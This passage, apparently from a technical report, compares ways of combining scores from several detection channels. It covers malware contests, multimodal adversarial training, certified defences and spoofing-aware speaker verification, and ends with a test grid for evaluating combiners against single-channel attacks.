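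The benefit of a monotone classifier also depends on the combiner. Suppose the monotone classifier gives a file a log-likelihood ratio of 5, but added content has lowered an ordinary classifier's ratio to −6. At a base rate of 1%, the monotone score alone would bring the file to log-odds of 0.40, but adding the ordinary score lowers them to −5.60. A system that adds the scores loses the monotone classifier's protection unless it also has a floor on the ordinary score or a separate threshold for the monotone one.

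A 2020 Microsoft contest tested the second option. Each entry had to detect at least 90% of malware with at most 1% false positives. Five attackers then tried to get 50 malicious Windows programs past each entry, which they could query but which returned only yes-or-no answers. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defence, which combined several detectors and flagged a file if any one of them did. The detectors included four decision-tree classifiers with different features or training data, a monotone classifier, detection rules for known malware, checks for suspicious padding, and a memory of files the defence had already flagged.

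| Defence | Attack files that evaded it |
|---|---|
| Winning entry | 23% |
| Second entry | 58% |
| Organisers' baseline | 94% |

The winning detector caught every file that an automated search had padded with benign content. But one team evaded it with all 50 programs by hiding the malicious code from static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The team needed only 741 queries across the contest. All the detector's classifiers depended on static analysis, so they shared this weakness. Quiring and colleagues suggest adding a classifier that observes the program while it runs.

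The contest didn't test the parts separately, so its results don't show how much the monotone classifier contributed. Flagging whatever any part flags also misses more misuse than summing the scores when evidence is spread across channels. In the three-channel example with no attack, the maximum rule detected 22% of misuse and the sum detected 65%.

### Microsoft's test of flipped verdicts

At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Parikh, Stewart and Treit described the stacked combiner that Microsoft used to detect malware. Its base classifiers had different training data and learning algorithms, and they examined different evidence, such as a file's structure, its behaviour in a test environment, and hashes that match similar files. The team tried some combiners that took yes-or-no verdicts and others that took probabilities.

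They simulated an attack on one base classifier by flipping its verdicts on a growing share of files. They reported that the combined system was robust to one compromised classifier at a 1% false-positive rate. In another test, they added classifiers with random outputs.

| Random classifiers added | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 0.89% | 96.0% |
| 10 | 0.91% | 95.8% |

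These are the company's own results from 2018, and both tests are milder than they seem. A combiner trained alongside random classifiers can learn to ignore them, whereas an attacker would target a classifier that was accurate during training. Flipping one verdict among many overlapping classifiers also removes less evidence than altering one channel out of three. The same presentation gives a false-positive rate of 0.0001% for one classifier at a high threshold, and robustness at 1% is little evidence of robustness at such strict settings.

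Parikh and colleagues also had to handle missing verdicts, because many base classifiers apply only to certain files. The combiner's inputs included flags for missing verdicts and combinations of those flags with other inputs. In one of their examples, only two of the listed classifiers returned a score, and both classified the file as clean, with malware probabilities of 1% and 7%. The combiner put the probability at 92%. It must have used other inputs, possibly including the pattern of missing verdicts, which attackers may be able to change.

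Some inputs in their evaluation leaked information about the labels. Removing the known leaks lowered the detection rate from 92% to 82% and raised the false-positive rate from about 0.26% to 0.37%. A combiner is especially prone to such leaks because its inputs come from many teams' classifiers, each with its own source of labels.

### Training on altered channels

An operator can also train the combiner on altered examples. The operator copies some misuse rows in the training table, replaces one score in each copy with a score from a random benign post, and keeps the "misuse" label. In logistic regression, this training can change only the weights and intercept, so an extreme enough score can still cancel the rest. A nonlinear combiner can learn to ignore one low score among several high ones, but it may behave unpredictably on attacks unlike the copies. After such training, Biggio and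 colleagues' support vector machine, described earlier, performed much better against fake fingerprints but much worse against fake faces.

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of training in joint models. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) proposes a training objective that balances how much performance falls when each source is corrupted, and a fusion layer designed to resist such corruption. Its experiments suggest that a model can withstand a corrupted source and remain accurate on clean data, but the paper leaves deliberate attacks on deep models to future work.

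More recently, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, trained joint models against attacks on every channel. They started from the observation that some channels are much easier to exploit than others. To a first approximation, a small change to a channel raises the model's error by at most the size of the change multiplied by the size of the gradient for that channel. Their method therefore adds a penalty to the training objective:

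penalty = β × (sum of the gradient sizes for all channels)

where β sets its strength. Channels with large gradients contribute most to the penalty, so training reduces their vulnerability most. For a logistic-regression combiner, the gradient for a score is proportional to its weight, so the same penalty would mainly discourage large weights.

They added the penalty to four existing methods for training on attacked examples. The table shows the largest gain on each dataset, at the stronger of two attack strengths. An item counts as correct under attack only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the change.

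| Task | Clean accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy under attack without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in videos | 78.8% | 79.2% | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| Humour in talks | 62.5% | 63.9% | 35.8% | 58.0% |
| Digits from images and sound | 67.7% | 62.2% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on the first two tasks, so improving robustness doesn't always reduce it. On digits, clean accuracy fell by more than five percentage points, and accuracy under attack improved but was still very low. Under the same strength of attack, the accuracy of models without any such training fell to between 0% and 7% on all three tasks.

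Protecting only the weakest channel was less effective than protecting all of them. On sentiment, with the first of the four methods, attacking only the video during training gave 51.9% accuracy under attack, penalising only the most vulnerable channel at each stage gave 62.6%, and penalising all the channels gave 68.5%.

These attacks changed the features that the model computes from each channel, which a sender can't edit directly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the inputs instead, the same sentiment model got only 9.6% right, although one trained with another of the four methods got 53.7%. A variant that also penalised the size of the features did best against feature attacks, at 75.8%, but got only 7.2% against input attacks because it had adapted to the particular limits in the feature test. An operator who trains on one type of attack should therefore test on another.

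### Guarantees against every attack of a given size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the decision, whereas tests can only show that particular attacks failed. *MMCert* (2024) presents what it calls the first certified defence for models with several channels. The defence draws many random samples from the parts of each input, runs the model on every sample, and combines the predictions. In experiments on road images with a second sensor channel and on emotion recognition, its guarantees were significantly better than those from an earlier method designed for single-channel models.

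The reasoning behind guarantees of this kind is a matter of counting. If an attacker alters r of a channel's n parts and each sample includes k of them, the share of samples with no altered part is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. Suppose a caption has 100 words, each sample includes five, and the attacker replaces four words. About 81% of the samples are then unaffected, so the attacker can change at most 19% of the votes. If more than 69% of the samples originally voted "misuse", the majority will still do so, however cleverly the attacker chose the words.

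However, each vote is based on only five words, which may be too few to recognise a threat. The system must also run the model many times for each post. If the attacker replaces the whole caption, every sample is affected and the guarantee no longer holds.

Clipping provides a simpler guarantee that holds however much one channel is changed. For each channel in turn, the operator replaces its log-likelihood ratio with the floor and checks whether the total still exceeds the threshold. If it does in every case, no attack on a single channel can prevent detection. In the three-channel example with a floor of −1, only about 6% of misuse meets this condition, far below the 23% detected when the attacker always alters the same channel, because an attacker who can choose the most incriminating channel for each post evades detection much more often. With the median, about 10% of misuse is certain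 to be detected under any single-channel attack, although the median detects less misuse in ordinary use.

Neither guarantee says anything about attacks on several channels that exceed its limits, or about misuse that the system would have missed anyway.

### The speaker-verification challenge

Voice log-in systems provide the best comparison of combiners on shared data. They pair a speaker recogniser with a spoofing detector, which flags fake recordings. A cloned voice is in effect an attack on the recogniser's score, and the spoofing detector is meant to catch it.

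*Baseline Systems for the First Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge* (Shim, Tak and colleagues, 2022) reports that a good speaker recogniser's equal error rate rose from 1.63% to 23.83% when the test included fake speech. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022) gives the results of the organisers' combined systems and 23 teams' entries on the same recordings.

| System | Equal error rate |
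|---|---|
| Speaker recogniser alone | 23.83% |
| Sum of raw scores | 19.31% |
| Neural network combining both systems' embeddings | 6.54% |
| Sum, with the spoofing score converted to between 0 and 1 | 1.71% |
| Third-best entry (combined embeddings) | 0.28% |
| Second-best entry (combined decisions and scores) | 0.21% |
| Best entry (combined scores) | 0.13% |

The raw spoofing score had dominated the sum, and converting it to a limited range reduced the error rate by a factor of 11. The conversion both put the scores on more similar scales and limited how far the spoofing score could move the total. Ten of the 23 entries did worse than this simple sum. The top three combined their evidence at different levels, but all used several recognisers and detectors, so their results don't show which level is best.

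The simple sum and the neural network differed in a way the overall rates don't show. Shim and colleagues found that the network was better at rejecting fakes, with an error rate of 0.78% compared with 1.76% for the sum. But learning to resist the attack had made the network worse at the system's original task of telling real speakers apart, where its error rate was 11.48% compared with 1.66% for the sum.

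Later work on the same data improved the combination without changing the underlying recogniser. *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification* reached an error rate of 1.53% by multiplying probabilities and retraining part of the system. Wang and colleagues reduced the error rate of a summed system from 20.46% to 2.73% by calibrating both scores first. Estimating log-likelihood ratios from the two scores together lowered it to 1.56%, and their nonlinear rule lowered it to 1.43%. The last two results each have a confidence interval of about ±0.23 percentage points, so the nonlinear rule's advantage on this dataset may be due to chance.

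The theoretical case for that rule is clearer. Wang and colleagues consider a recording with a 30% probability of being the right person, 65% of being someone else, and 5% of being fake. If all errors are equally bad, the system should reject the recording, because there is a 70% chance that it is illegitimate. The linear rule accepts it because 0.30² is greater than 0.65 × 0.05, which means the low probability of a fake offsets the high probability of the wrong person.

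The difference was larger on newer, harder recordings. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured a weighted sum of three error rates: rejecting the right person, accepting another person, and accepting a fake. Switching from a linear to a nonlinear combination of the same two systems roughly halved this sum on the development data, from 0.721 to 0.366. In 2024, *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* reported that the same switch reduced it from 0.0508 to 0.0289 on its own test, and *ASASVIcomtech* found that a nonlinear combination of calibrated scores beat a linear one.

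Kurnaz and colleagues improved the results further by training the final layers of the recogniser and detector together, but again with a trade-off. On the evaluation data, the cost fell from 0.251 to 0.196 and the error rate on fakes fell from 11.9% to 7.6%, while the error rate for telling speakers apart rose from 4.2% to 8.0%. The researchers had set the cost of accepting a fake at twice that of accepting another person, so the training gave priority to rejecting fakes.

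The 2022 results also depended on the fakes being of a familiar type. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, a 2026 competition entry by Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, reports a 0.16% error rate at detecting fakes similar to those in training, but much weaker results on unseen datasets. A better combiner can't compensate for a spoofing detector that fails on new fakes.

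### When disagreement is normal

All these rules respond to a channel that disagrees with the others, but channels can disagree for innocent reasons. A news report may quote a threat over pictures of a studio, and a joke may depend on a cheerful voice reading grim words. In such cases, the channel that scores the post as harmless is often right. A floor discards part of that channel's evidence, so the false positives it causes will tend to be posts by journalists, satirists and people who repost abuse to condemn it.

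In the three-channel model, few unaltered posts have scores that disagree as sharply as those of the attacked example post. Among a million unaltered posts with 1% misuse, about 76 benign posts and three misuse posts show this much disagreement. If attackers add 100 altered posts with the same pattern, more than half of all posts with that pattern are attacks.

However, assuming that the scores are independent ignores things like irony and quotation, which can produce the same pattern in benign posts. If this happens in just one benign post in 1,000, another 990 benign posts join the group, and only about 9% of the group is misuse. Treating the pattern as proof of tampering would then be wrong about ten times for every attack it caught. An odd-one-out network has the same problem.

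Sometimes the harm comes from the mismatch between channels, as when a caption that is innocent on its own mocks the victim in a violent picture. A rule that drops the channel that disagrees with the others would discard part of the evidence. In the earlier posts about refugees, by contrast, the separate scores wouldn't disagree.

It is better to use disagreement between channels to select posts for closer review, either by a joint classifier that reads all the channels together or by a human. With the figures above, this adds about 1,170 posts per million, which many platforms can afford to review. Attackers can increase that number by posting harmless items with mismatched channels, so the operator should limit how many reviews one account can trigger.

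### A test grid

An operator can compare combiners by testing them under the same conditions. The operator should set the thresholds on unaltered benign traffic so that every combiner has the same false-positive rate. The table shows each combiner's detection rate under each condition for the three equally good channels, at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Condition | Plain sum | Floor of −1 |
|---|---|---|
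| All channels present, no attack | 65% | 62% |
| One channel missing | 40% | 39% |
| One score lowered by 2 | 22% | 28% |
| One score as low as possible | 0% | 23% |
| All three scores lowered by 1 | 9% | 8% |
| All three scores lowered by 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Real channels differ, so the grid needs a separate row for each channel that might be missing or attacked. An average over channels could hide a failure as large as the neural network's in the speaker-verification challenge. If a system can detect that a channel is missing, it can use a threshold set for that case. In the attacked rows it must keep its normal threshold, because it won't detect that an attack is happening.

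The attacked rows should include scores from the adaptive red-teaming described earlier as well as the artificial worst case. The operator should also repeat these rows using benign items with deliberately raised scores, and record the false-positive rate.

The benign sample has to be large enough to set the threshold. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 10,000 benign items produce about ten false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 items, the range narrows to about 0.08–0.12%. The sample should include plenty of quotation, satire and news reporting, because those are the benign posts that a floor or a trimmed rule is most likely to misclassify.
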